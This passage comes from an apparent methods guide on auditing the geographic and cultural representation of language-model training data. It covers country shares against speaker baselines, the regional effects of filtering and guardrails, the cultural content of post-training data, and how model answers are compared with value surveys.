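Spain's share of the text is almost four times its share of Spanish speakers, while Mexico's and Colombia's shares of the text are little more than half their shares of speakers. The United States has 57.4 million Spanish speakers, more than any country except Mexico, but it isn't among the five most common locations in the text. Its share of the text therefore can't be above Chile's 3.96%, so its ratio of text share to speaker share is at most 0.41.

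Evenness measures capture almost none of this. For just the five countries in the table, the effective number is 3.8 for the text and 4.2 for the speakers, so the two are almost equally even. But the divergence between them is 0.11 (a distance of 0.33), mainly because Spain has the largest share of the text and Mexico has the largest share of the speakers.

Some of these ratios depend on the choice of total. According to The Diplomat in Spain's *El español supera por primera vez los 600 millones de hablantes* (2024), the 600 million Spanish speakers consist of almost 500 million native speakers, about 78 million people with limited competence and more than 24 million students. A year later, Instituto Cervantes' *El español* (2025) put the number of native speakers at 520 million and the wider total at over 630 million. Switching between the native-speaker total and the wider total changes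 every ratio by about a fifth. The text shares also cover countries where few people speak Spanish. Comparing only the five countries in the table lowers Chile's ratio from 1.2 to 0.9, so the data don't show whether Chile has too much text or too little.

The gap between Spain and Mexico is much more reliable, because dividing one country's ratio by the other's cancels out the total. Spain has 6.4 times as much text per speaker as Mexico.

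Sampling error also matters more for the smaller shares. Sahu and colleagues drew about 10,000 Spanish-language documents, but only the cultural ones with a location count here. If 3,000 qualified, Chile's share would have a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points either way, so its ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4. A more serious risk is that the labelling model may have chosen Spain when a Spanish-language text gave few clues about location. The published checks couldn't detect this error.

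### Entity counts and national wealth

In the Swahili news that Faisal and colleagues mapped, the in-country share was only about 17%, counting Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda. The United States, France and China were well represented, while 156 countries and territories were absent. Among the Swahili-speaking countries, Tanzania and Kenya were slightly overrepresented relative to their share of speakers, while Uganda and Rwanda were underrepresented.

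They also compared the English questions in four question-answering datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | In-country share | Absent countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Real Google searches | 80% | 49 |
| SQuAD | Annotators | 63% | 93 |
| TyDi-QA | Annotators | 57% | 113 |
| MLQA | Annotators | 53% | 80 |

Natural Questions does best on both measures, and Faisal and colleagues call it an exemplar of a representative dataset. India ranks third among the countries in Natural Questions but seventh in SQuAD. The other three datasets contain practically no entities from Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa. Natural Questions does better partly because it is larger, which reduces the number of absent countries. MLQA has the lowest in-country share but fewer absent countries than SQuAD or TyDi-QA, so the dataset that ranks last depends on the measure.

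To find out what determines these counts, Faisal and colleagues fitted linear models that predict the logarithm of a country's entity count from facts about the country. They fitted and tested each model five times, using four fifths of the data for fitting and the rest for testing. The table shows how much of the variation each model explained.

| Predictors | TyDi-QA | MLQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
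|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 51% | 56% | 52% | 54% |
| Population | 27% | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| GDP per person | 18% | 18% | 13% | 14% |
| Land area | 11% | 17% | 14% | 15% |
| GDP and distance | 55% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| GDP, distance and population | 53% | 55% | 53% | 55% |

GDP, the size of a country's economy, is the best single predictor for every dataset. Adding population to GDP and distance makes the predictions no better and usually slightly worse. Faisal and colleagues take this as further proof that the datasets don't represent the underlying populations. That goes a little too far, because GDP is population multiplied by income per person, so it already carries information about population. The stronger evidence is that GDP alone explains much more than population alone.

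Studies of image captions have since found the same pattern. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, a country's share of the captions has an average correlation of 0.78 with its share of world GDP across five collections. Changing the language changes individual countries' shares but doesn't remove the pattern. In Wikipedia captions, the American share falls from 20.0% in English to 8.5% in a mix of French, German, Spanish and Japanese, but the ten largest economies still account for 53.5% of the mix. *Where Do Images Come From?* reports a correlation of 0.81 with GDP for one large collection, compared with 0.32 for population and 0.35 for the number of internet users. The number of people online therefore doesn't fully explain the shortage of text about poorer countries.

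The make-up of training data may also affect how well a model serves different regions. Faisal and colleagues tested two models on Telugu questions from TyDi-QA. The model trained on original Telugu questions did about equally well on Asian and European topics. The model trained on SQuAD and machine translations of it scored almost 20 percentage points lower on Asian topics than on European ones. The comparison can't separate the effect of geography from that of translation quality, and in Indonesian the model trained on original questions performed less evenly across regions than the other model.

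### Noise floors

Two samples from the same source rarely match exactly, so a measured distance partly reflects noise. An auditor can estimate the noise by splitting one sample at random, measuring the distance between the halves, and repeating this many times. A measured distance between two countries is evidence of a real difference only if it is clearly larger than the distances between halves.

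Al Ghussin and colleagues did this for their locale topic distributions, which describe how a locale's text divides among 14 cultural categories. For each of the 4,715 locales with at least 1,000 sampled documents, they split the documents in half 50 times. The median distance between halves was 0.0005, and 95% of distances were below 0.0019. They then compared locales that share a language.

| Locales compared | Distance |
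|---|---|
| Arabic in Egypt and Morocco | 0.079 |
| English in India and the United States | 0.071 |
| Chinese in mainland China and Taiwan | 0.047 |
| A pair of Spanish locales | 0.035 |
| A pair of Portuguese locales | 0.028 |

All five distances are far above the noise. The noise floor is even lower for samples this large, with 95% of distances due to noise below 0.0009. For locales with 1,000 to 2,000 documents, the figure is 0.0028, so small locales need a separate floor.

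A distance of 0.079 is modest, even if it is far above the noise. With only two categories, it would be roughly the distance between a 50–50 split and a 59–41 split. It compares mixes of topics rather than countries, so it can't be compared with the 0.33 for Spanish text and speakers. The method that assigns topics to categories spreads each topic thinly over all 14, which pulls every locale towards the same even mix and probably makes the distances too small.

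Splitting documents at random measures only sampling noise. Both halves of the Egyptian sample share any labelling errors specific to Egyptian text, so those errors cancel out when comparing the halves but not when comparing Egypt with Morocco. When Al Ghussin and colleagues scrambled the topic labels, all five pairs stayed above the noise floor every time, although their order often changed. The locales therefore probably differ, but this result doesn't make it likely that Arabic varies more between countries than English does.

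### Locales that rest on one website

The same test fails when most of a locale's text comes from one website. Suppose a locale has 10,000 documents and 6,000 are from a hotel-booking portal. A random split puts about 3,000 of the portal's pages in each half, so the halves match almost perfectly and the noise floor looks low. If all of the portal's pages and 30% of the other pages are about travel, then travel makes up 72% of the locale's documents, compared with 30% without the portal. A comparison with another country would then mostly measure the difference between a booking site and ordinary web text.

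In FineWeb and FineWeb-2, about a third of the locales get more than half of their documents from one domain. The median locale that Al Ghussin and colleagues examined draws on 116 domains, but its largest domain supplies 35% of the documents.

Auditors can calculate the effective number for websites as well as countries, which reveals the problem that a count of domains misses. A locale where one site has 60% of the documents and 100 others have 0.4% each has 101 sites but an effective number of only 12. Auditors can also recompute each result without the largest site, or cap the number of documents from any one site. To estimate the noise floor, they can split the data in half by website instead of by document. If the distance between two countries is no larger than the distance between two random sets of websites from the same country, it is little evidence that the countries differ.

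### Who makes datasets and whom they represent

Researchers have applied the same measures to the organisations that make datasets. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research collective, traced 3,916 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024 to 659 organisations in 67 countries. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports a Gini index for the makers' countries of 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. North American and European organisations made the datasets containing 93% of the text tokens (words or pieces of words), while African and South American organisations together account for less than 0.2%. The text datasets were for post-training, so the text figures don't describe web corpora such as FineWeb.

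The number of countries with at least one dataset maker has risen every year, but the Gini index hasn't changed significantly since 2013. New countries have joined with small datasets while the largest makers have kept growing, so a report that counted only absent countries would show steady progress.

Longpre and colleagues assign each dataset to the country where its maker is headquartered, even if the text came from elsewhere. The collective's first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), found that even datasets in languages of the Global South almost always came from North American or European makers and web sources, though it cautions that this is hard to measure precisely.

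*AtlasNLP* records both the countries that datasets represent and the countries where their makers work. It covers 13,462 datasets described in papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Only 18.2% of the records specify which country the dataset represents. These records omit 39 of 197 countries, and the United States, China, India, Britain and Germany account for 36.4% of all country mentions. Pairing every country with each of 30 tasks, such as translation or question answering, leaves 79.2% of the pairs without a dataset.

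For some of the countries, the table compares the share of datasets about a country that had at least one maker there with the share of the country's own output that is about that country.

| Country | Datasets about it with a local maker | Its output that is about itself |
|---|---|---|
| China | 75% | 62% |
| United States | 60% | 27% |
| India | 54% | 51% |
| Brazil | 39% | 60% |
| Nigeria | 22% | 28% |
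| Egypt | 11% | 12% |

Only 6 of the 55 datasets about Egypt had a maker at an Egyptian institution. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough data to compare, fewer than half of the datasets about the country had a local maker. *AtlasNLP* classifies makers by the location of their institution, so a maker counted as foreign may be from the country the dataset is about. An Egyptian linguist in Michigan, for example, counts as American. Still, researchers at institutions abroad make most of the decisions about what to collect and how to label it.

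Records with no stated country probably bias these figures. English appears in 70.7% of them, against 49.9% of records with a stated country, so English-speaking countries are likely to have more datasets than the counts suggest. *AtlasNLP* also counts a dataset of 500 sentences the same as one of 5 million. It leaves out datasets that were never described in an ACL paper, so a country with a count of zero may still have datasets.

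### Choosing a baseline

Ratios and distances both need a baseline, and data alone can't determine which baseline is right. The choice depends on what the text is for and who has a claim to be represented in it.

The argument for using the number of speakers as the baseline is that a language model should serve everyone who uses the language, so each person should count equally. This baseline also exposes the effects of poverty and poor internet access instead of treating them as normal. However, the number of speakers is debatable. Including people with limited Spanish, for example, gives more weight to countries like the United States, where many people use Spanish alongside English.

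Internet users are the better baseline for judging a crawler, because people who are offline publish no web pages for it to collect. Suppose country A has 100 million speakers, 30% of them online, and country B has 50 million, 90% of them online. A has 67% of the speakers but only 40% of the internet users. If A has 45% of the text, it is underrepresented relative to its speakers and overrepresented relative to its internet users. The crawler has not undersampled A's internet users, but a model trained on the text will still have learned too little about A for the number of people there.

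Giving every country an equal share makes sense when the aim is for a model to know something about each of them. Uruguay has as many laws, school subjects and public holidays as Mexico, and a model needs roughly as much text to learn them. A baseline set by number of speakers would leave Uruguay with very little. But equal shares give a citizen of a small country far more weight than a citizen of a large one. Spanish is an official language in 20 countries, so each would get 5%. Mexico's ratio would rise from 0.61 to 2.7, so Mexico would appear to have too much text even though it has the most neglected speakers.

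Some people would prefer to compare the counts with what readers want to know. Faisal and colleagues think that GDP should ideally have no influence on coverage and that a mix of speaker numbers and distance would be best. But they concede that Western culture and politics affect the whole world, so heavy coverage of rich countries may partly reflect what people everywhere are interested in. Search queries such as those in Natural Questions measure that interest directly, but they leave out people who don't search, and people can hardly search for things they have never had the chance to read about.

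Because the ideal mix of factors is subjective, Faisal and colleagues decline to give datasets a single representativeness score, and Longpre and colleagues avoid saying what a fair Gini index would be. But an auditor who has to advise on what to collect has to choose a standard. For most corpora meant to serve the general public, the best main baseline is the number of speakers, combined with a minimum amount of text for every country so that small ones are still represented. Also reporting the ratios for internet users helps show whether a shortage comes from the crawler or from the web itself, since recrawling can fix only the first.

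## How filtering and post-training change the mix

A country's share of a raw crawl can differ from its share of the training text because developers discard most of what a crawler collects. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) applied standard filters to a pool of web text. Three simple filters, each used alone, left 28.2%, 45.3% and 50.4% of the text, and a reconstruction of the RefinedWeb recipe left 13%.

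If every country lost the same fraction of its text, the shares would stay the same. Otherwise they change as follows:

share after = share before × (country's survival rate / overall survival rate)

Suppose Kenya supplies 0.5% of the raw text. If a filter keeps 10% of Kenyan text and 13% of all text, Kenya's share falls to 0.5% × 10/13 = 0.38%. The same three-point gap has little effect when the filter keeps most of the text. If it keeps 70% of Kenyan text and 73% of all text, Kenya's share falls only to 0.48%.

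### Locating websites from their "about" pages

To compare how often pages from different countries survive filtering, an auditor has to know where the pages come from before any filter runs, and country-code domains identify the origin of too few of them. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) instead used the pages where sites describe their owners. For *AboutMe*, they searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for addresses containing "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio", and paired each of these pages with a random page from the same site. The dataset covers 10.3 million sites, three quarters of which belong to organisations.

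They ran the geoparser Mordecai 3 on the "about" pages and gave each site the country its page mentioned most often. This located 63.2% of the sites, whereas country-code domain endings would have located 10.38%.

A hand check of 200 "about" pages found that 91.0% really mentioned the country assigned to them. But only 79.46% of the owners came from or were based in the country their page mentioned most, since a company may also list the countries it ships to. An auditor interested in publisher location should therefore expect at least one label in five to be wrong.

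The method finds many sites that server lookups miss. In this dataset, India has 11% as many sites as the United States, and Nigeria has 1%. When Dodge and colleagues looked up servers for pages in C4, they got 3.4% and 0.03%. The two collections differ, but much of the gap probably comes from Indian and Nigerian sites on foreign servers.

### Ten filters and their removal rates

Lucy and colleagues then ran ten filters on the random pages. Six of them judge quality and four identify English.

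| Filter | What it keeps | Where developers used it |
|---|---|---|
| WikiWebBooks | Text like Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | GPT-3 |
| OpenWeb | Text like pages linked from Reddit | The Pile |
| WikiRefs | Text like pages that Wikipedia cites | LLaMA, RedPajama |
| Wiki | Text like Wikipedia | Part of the mix for GPT-3 and PaLM |
| Wikipedia perplexity | Text that a simple model of Wikipedia predicts well | CCNet |
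| Gopher rules | Pages of ordinary length with little repetition and some common English words | Gopher, RefinedWeb |
| fastText | English score of at least 0.50 or 0.65 | LLaMA (0.50), RefinedWeb (0.65) |
| CLD2 | English score of at least 0.50 | The Pile |
| CLD3 | English score of at least 0.70 | Multilingual C4 |
| langdetect | English score of at least 0.99 | C4 |

They applied the Gopher rules as published. For the other filters, they removed about the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, or somewhat less where many scores were tied. The table shows the regions with the lowest and highest removal rates under the Gopher rules.

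| Region | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| Northern Europe, Western Europe, Northern America, Central Asia | 26% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 27% |
| Northern Africa, Western Asia, South-eastern Asia | 29% |
| Southern Asia | 30% |
| Eastern Asia | 31% |

These gaps are small. 69% of Eastern Asian pages survive, compared with 74% of Northern European ones, so the ratio of Eastern Asian to Northern European pages falls by about 7%. CLD2 removed Eastern Asian pages 2.4 times as often as Northern European ones, but it removed only about 5% of pages overall. If it removed 4% of the Northern European pages and 9.6% of the Eastern Asian ones, the ratio would fall by only 6%.

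Some of the regional differences come from subject matter. The classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit put 32% of news sites in its top tenth, while most filters gave low scores to the sites of shops and manufacturers. In Eastern Asia, 29.2% of sites were about equipment and production, one of these low-scoring topics.

When Lucy and colleagues used regressions to hold topic, page length and type of owner constant, all four language filters still gave Asian pages the lowest scores of any continent. The published coefficients imply that fastText scored an Asian page about 0.19 standard deviations below a similar American one. The WikiWebBooks classifier scored the Asian page 0.06 standard deviations above the American one. Topic made a larger difference, with fastText scores for law firms and online shops 0.68 standard deviations apart.

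They also found no reliable link between a country's GDP and its filter scores once they excluded China. GDP may therefore have more effect on how much text mentions a country than on which of its pages survive filtering.

This study probably underestimates the regional gaps that language filters produce. Its dataset contains only pages that fastText had scored above 0.5 for English, so the pages most likely to be removed were already missing. Lucy and colleagues also tested each filter alone, whereas developers use several in a row.

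### English pages that fail a language filter

A language filter usually gives a whole page one score for how likely it is to be English, and the developer discards pages below a cutoff. Lucy and colleagues found two reasons this removes English text from countries where English isn't the main language. The software sometimes mistakes English for another language when a passage is full of local names of people, products and places. Other pages contain two languages, because the writer mixes them or the site prints a translation beside the English. The other language was often Chinese in Eastern Asia, Spanish in Latin America and Polish in Eastern Europe.

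An English version of the koshari recipe might also list its ingredients in Arabic. If fastText gives the page a score of 0.6, the page passes the cutoff of 0.50 but fails the cutoff of 0.65. An English-only corpus with the stricter cutoff loses the whole recipe, including the paragraphs entirely in English. Scoring each paragraph separately would keep most of those paragraphs, though it wouldn't help with ones full of unfamiliar names.

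Developers still use such rules. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes the pipeline for Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. The pipeline uses the 0.65 cutoff and also requires at least two common English words.

Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal the harm filtering does. *FineVision* (2025), which introduces an open dataset of images and text, cites a finding by Pouget and colleagues that keeping only English captions weakened a model's cultural understanding but raised its scores on Western-centric tests.

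Some evidence about quality filters is more reassuring. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extended an English classifier for educational text to other languages and trained a model on the pages the classifier selected. On one regional and one cultural benchmark, that model did about as well as one trained on data from a multilingual filter. This suggests that extending the classifier added no bias, but it provides little evidence about the bias of filtering itself, since both models were trained on filtered text.

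### Counting names before and after filtering

An auditor can also count the people named in a corpus before and after each filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) did this in *What Are They Filtering Out?* with five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from a 2024 crawl. They marked names with spaCy, linked them to a table of people based on Wikidata, and sorted the people into "Western" and "post-colonial". The post-colonial group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

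Five filters for toxic language each removed less than 5% of the mentions in any group. Two quality classifiers removed far more. The one trained on pages linked from Reddit removed 42% of the mentions of Western people and 40% of the mentions of post-colonial people, while the one trained on Wikipedia removed 15% and 16%. Even so, the balance between these groups hardly changed. Post-colonial people accounted for 16.1% of mentions before filtering, 16.5% after the Reddit-based classifier and 15.9% after the Wikipedia-based one. However, the groups are so broad that large changes for single countries could go unnoticed, and the counts exclude people without a Wikipedia page.

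*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise by world region and added three guardrails. A guardrail is a separate model that checks prompts and answers while a language model is in use and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. It doesn't change the training text, but it can limit what users read or ask about a place.

Stranisci and colleagues audited four filters: HateBase, a list of slurs; a list of sexual words that Google used for C4; the toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus; and HateBERT, a classifier of abusive language. They also audited three guardrails: Meta's Llama-Guard, the academic model MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. To link sentences to regions, they looked up the birthplaces of named people in Wikidata and searched for words for nationalities. The table leaves out HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% of sentences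 for every region.

| Region | HateBase | Sexual words | Dolma | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central America | under 1% | 99% | 8% | 96% | 66% | 99% |
| Eastern Asia | 3% | 82% | 31% | 52% | 60% | 83% |
| Eastern Europe | 13% | 76% | 11% | 44% | 19% | 75% |
| Caribbean | 3% | 71% | 28% | 32% | 40% | 56% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 9% | 70% | 20% | 37% | 26% | 47% |
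| Northern America | 7% | 65% | 22% | 30% | 41% | 62% |
| Northern Europe | 9% | 49% | 33% | 12% | 29% | 41% |
| Western Europe | 15% | 46% | 29% | 7% | 27% | 38% |
| Southern Asia | 2% | 43% | 45% | 26% | 23% | 32% |
| Western Asia | 16% | 35% | 30% | 8% | 25% | 39% |

These percentages cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't show how much of the text about a region each filter flags. Suppose 10,000 sentences mention region A and the filters flag 100 of them, 99 for sexual words. The table would show 99% for A, although the word list flags only about 1% of the sentences about A. If another 10,000 sentences mention region B and the filters flag 1,000 of them, 460 for sexual words, the table would show only 46% for B, although the list flags a larger share of the sentences about B, 4.6%.

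The Central American figures therefore mean that nearly all the flagged sentences about the region contained a sexual word, not that filters remove almost everything about it. A few adult sites repeating the same sentences could produce such uniform rates, and capping the number of sentences from each site would test that. The guardrails flagged sentences about Western Asia about as rarely as those about Western Europe, so the rest of the table doesn't divide neatly into the West and everywhere else.

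Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately overrepresented sentences the systems disagreed on, so these percentages aren't error rates for flagged text in general.

### Cultural content after pretraining

Post-training needs its own measurements because it can create differences that the pretrained model didn't have. For example, *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) compared how varied a Llama model's survey answers were for Western and other populations, and found a gap that appeared only at the first stage of instruction training.

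Sahu and colleagues describe a "culture funnel", in which cultural content declines consistently from pretraining to reasoning data. The fourth column below gives their totals. The last column shows those totals recalculated from their figures for 11 subjects, as if every dataset had the same mix of subjects as CulturaX.

| Dataset | Stage | Mathematics | Cultural share | With CulturaX's subjects |
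|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 0.1% | 64.99% | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instructions | 42% | 12.06% | 26% |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences | 4% | 17.89% | 23% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 89% | 0.76% | 11% |

The total share rises by almost half between instructions and preferences, but it declines steadily when the same subjects are compared. However, the difference between 26% and 23% is too small to trust because the culture labels agree only weakly with human judgement, and the 11% is based on very few examples, including just 73 prompts about humanities and arts.

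The mix of subjects explains part of the drop in cultural content after pretraining. If Dolci had the same mix of subjects as CulturaX, its cultural share would be 14 percentage points higher, about a quarter of the 53-point gap. If CulturaX had Dolci's mix, its share would fall from 65% to 35%, more than half of the gap. Both estimates are valid, but they differ because cultural content is less common in Dolci within every subject, so changing Dolci's mix has less effect.

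Text length could explain much of the rest. The labelling model processed whole web documents but only the prompts in post-training data, and longer texts are more likely to contain a cultural reference. If each 50-word passage has a 5% chance of containing one, a 50-word prompt has a 5% chance, but a 1,000-word page has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). The two would seem very different even though cultural references are equally common per word. Labelling only the prompts also misses any cultural references in the answers.

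Comparing prompts with prompts avoids the problem of length. Sahu and colleagues also labelled ShareLM, a collection of real conversations that users of AI models chose to share, and found cultural content in 23.92% of them. Dolci has about half that share, not counting examples about code and the use of software tools, which Sahu and colleagues left out. If none of the roughly 640,000 examples they didn't label are cultural, the share for the full dataset is 8.5%. The comparison with ShareLM is better evidence of a shortage than the comparison with web pages, though people who share their conversations may not be typical users.

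Post-training data can have a high share of cultural content, as in the Aya Dataset (67.99%) and PRISM (50.30%), which both drew on contributors from many countries. But these datasets are far smaller than Dolci.

Another signal, the balance of American and British English, hardly changes between pre-training and post-training data. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, took 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour", and calculated how often the American form was used in each pair. In C4, the American share was 75% for spelling and 67% for vocabulary. Across 21 post-training datasets, it was 76% for both kinds combined, rising to 81% in preference and safety data. Mathematics problems don't distort this measure the way they distort the cultural share, because it ignores text with none of the listed words. However, it can't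 identify a writer's country, since Indian and Nigerian writers also use British forms.

### Training on cultural examples

Sahu and colleagues used Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, to test whether selecting cultural examples can help when post-training data has too little cultural content. They translated about 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 languages, which made 3.1 million examples, and kept the 15% with cultural content. They then trained the finished model further on these.

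In a separate test, they trained the base model on all 3.1 million examples, with and without tags giving each example's subject, task, type of culture, location and language. They randomly removed many of the tags so that the model would also learn to work without them. The table shows scores and changes in percentage points.

| Test | Finished model | After cultural examples | Base model, all examples | With tags added |
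|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (social norms) | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday knowledge) | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |

Selecting cultural examples barely improved performance on norms and reduced it on mathematics. This is a weak test of whether more cultural data would help, because the selected examples were translations of only about 7,000 different English prompts, and translating a question about Thanksgiving into Swahili, for example, does not add information about Kenya.

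Tags raised the model's NormAd score by 8.0 points when it answered prompts in several languages directly, but lowered its score by 3.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning first. Sahu and colleagues ran each version once, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. They also added all five kinds of tag together, so the experiment can't show that the cultural tags produced the gain.

### A before-and-after audit

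This kind of audit requires the unfiltered text and the filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers release neither their filtering code nor the results. Outsiders can therefore audit open pipelines such as Dolma's, but not those of most commercial models.

1. Draw a random sample of raw pages and label their countries before filtering. Give each page an identifier so that its label stays with it, and keep unlabelled pages as a group of their own.
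2. Run the filters in the developer's order and record which step removes each page. Run each filter alone on the raw sample too, since an early filter may remove pages that a later one would also have caught.
3. Calculate each country's survival rate and share after every step, as in the made-up example below.

| | Raw pages | After language filter | After quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
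| All countries | 100,000 | 92,000 | 44,000 |
| Egypt's share | 4.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |

4. Check whether there are enough pages. Egypt's overall survival rate of 30% has a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points with 4,000 raw pages, but 9 points with only 100. The margins are wider if many pages come from the same site.
5. Compare survival rates within subjects. If Egyptian and British recipes survive equally often, but Egypt has more online shops, the filter is selecting by subject. Egypt's share still falls, but a different language filter wouldn't fix it.
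6. Read some of the removed pages from each country. Losing 70% of a country's pages does little harm if they are spam, and a lot if they are local news.
7. For post-training data, label the same kind of text at every stage. Compare prompts with web passages of similar length, label the answers separately, and report results both with the original subjects and with a common mix. Count examples as well as percentages, because a small dataset can have a high cultural share and still contain only a few examples about Egypt.

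## Comparing a model's answers with national value surveys

Researchers ask a model questions from an international survey and compare its answers with the ones people gave. This can test, for example, whether the model's answers about religion, family or authority resemble those of Egyptians. An audit of training text can show that the model learned from little Egyptian writing, but it can't show this.

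### The surveys

Most studies use the World Values Survey, an academic project that has asked people about their values in seven waves since 1981. Wave 7 ran from 2017 to 2022 and reached 94,728 people in 64 countries and territories, according to *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024). Interviewers asked everyone the same 290 questions, including 31 about personal details such as age, religion and income. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) uses a later release that covers 66 countries and territories.

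*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of respondents for 59 countries. The samples range from 1,000 people in Chile, Cyprus and Uruguay to 4,018 in Canada, and many countries, including Egypt, have 1,200. If half of 1,200 people choose an answer, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

The Integrated Values Surveys combine the World Values Survey with the European Values Study, which asks the same questions about values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) uses each country's most recent data since 2005. The data cover 112 countries and territories, 107 of which had answers to all the questions the paper needed. At least 46 of the 112 did not take part in wave 7 of the World Values Survey, so their data come from earlier waves or from the European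 study.

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organisation, runs the Global Attitudes surveys, which deal more with politics, the media and current affairs than the World Values Survey does. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, combined 2,203 Pew questions with 353 from wave 7 of the World Values Survey to make a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. Not every country has answers to every question, so two countries' scores can be based on different questions.

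All of these surveys leave people out. Only four of the 59 countries that Jian and colleagues list are in sub-Saharan Africa (Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe), and India, France and South Africa are missing. The World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into any language that at least 15% of a country's people speak as their first language, so speakers of smaller languages have to answer in another one. Researchers also usually drop people who answered "don't know", which can matter on questions that many people avoid. Researchers can't use wave 7 to test whether a model represents Malawi or Saudi Arabia, and corpus audits tend to find little text from places like these.

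### From a question to a set of answers

Researchers first choose survey questions that make sense to ask a model. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) kept 101 questions or groups of questions. They left out any that name a country's parties or institutions, and any about the respondent's own life, such as health or happiness. Liu, Kaneko and Chu kept 144 on similar grounds. Jian and colleagues kept the 160 questions that respondents in all 59 countries had answered and that shared a topic with at least one other such question.

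Researchers then turn the survey question into a prompt. Tao and colleagues told the model, "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", and then gave the question and the permitted answers. They repeated this with ten versions of the description, such as "typical person" or "world citizen", and averaged the results.

A survey gives a spread of answers for each country, such as 60% for one option and 40% for another. There are three common ways to get a spread from a model:

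- **Token probabilities.** When a model is about to write its answer, it has a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the options are A to D, and the model gives them 0.48, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.04, with the other 0.20 going to words such as "The". Dividing by the 0.80 that went to valid options gives 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%.
- **Repeated sampling.** The researcher asks the same question many times and counts the answers. *WorldValuesBench* uses 120 answers to represent people in cities, which leaves a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points.
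- **Stated percentages.** The researcher asks the model to write out what share of people would choose each option.

Collecting token probabilities takes little compute, but many companies don't release them for their commercial models. Durmus and colleagues also note that models trained on human feedback tend to put too much probability on one option. Jian and colleagues found that token probabilities agreed closely with written answers for their models.

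Stated percentages avoid overconfidence, and Liu, Kaneko and Chu chose them because earlier research had found them the most accurate of the three. They are good evidence of what a model can report about public opinion, but weaker evidence of the opinions it will give users. A model might estimate correctly that 30% of people oppose something and yet never oppose it when a user asks for its view.

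Some studies collect only one answer per prompt. Wedgwood and colleagues, for example, collected 21,008 answers, one for each combination of 101 questions, 13 pairings of language and country, four models and four prompts. That is enough to see whether answers change with the prompt, but not to see how much they vary when the same prompt is repeated.

Finally, the researcher compares the model's answers with each country's. What this comparison tests depends on the prompt. A prompt that names no country tests the model's default answers, while a prompt that names one tests whether the model can answer as people there would. Translating the question tests whether the language alone brings the answers closer to those of its speakers. A model can pass one test and fail another, so a claim that it "matches Egypt" needs to specify the prompt.

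### Scores for a set of answers

Durmus and colleagues score a model as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over all questions. Jian and colleagues use 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of that distance. A distance of 0.3 gives a score of 0.70 by the first formula and 0.91 by the second, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable.

Both scores ignore the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a country chooses option 1 of 4, "very important". A model that always chooses option 2, "rather important", and a model that always chooses option 4, "not at all important", both get a Jensen-Shannon score of 0 because neither ever chooses option 1, although the first model's answer is much closer to the country's.

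Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. For K ordered options it is

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, for k from 1 to K − 1

where F(k) is the share of people who chose option k or a lower one, and G(k) is the same share for the model. In the example, the model that chooses option 2 has a distance of 1, because all of its answers are one step away, and the model that chooses option 4 has a distance of 3. Dividing by K − 1 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu, Kaneko and Chu subtract this from 1 to get a score, following Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which compared models with 60 demographic groups in the United States.

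Wasserstein distance assumes that the answer options are ordered and evenly spaced. Some questions have options with no order, such as a choice between freedom and security or a list of national goals. For these, Wedgwood and colleagues used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares.

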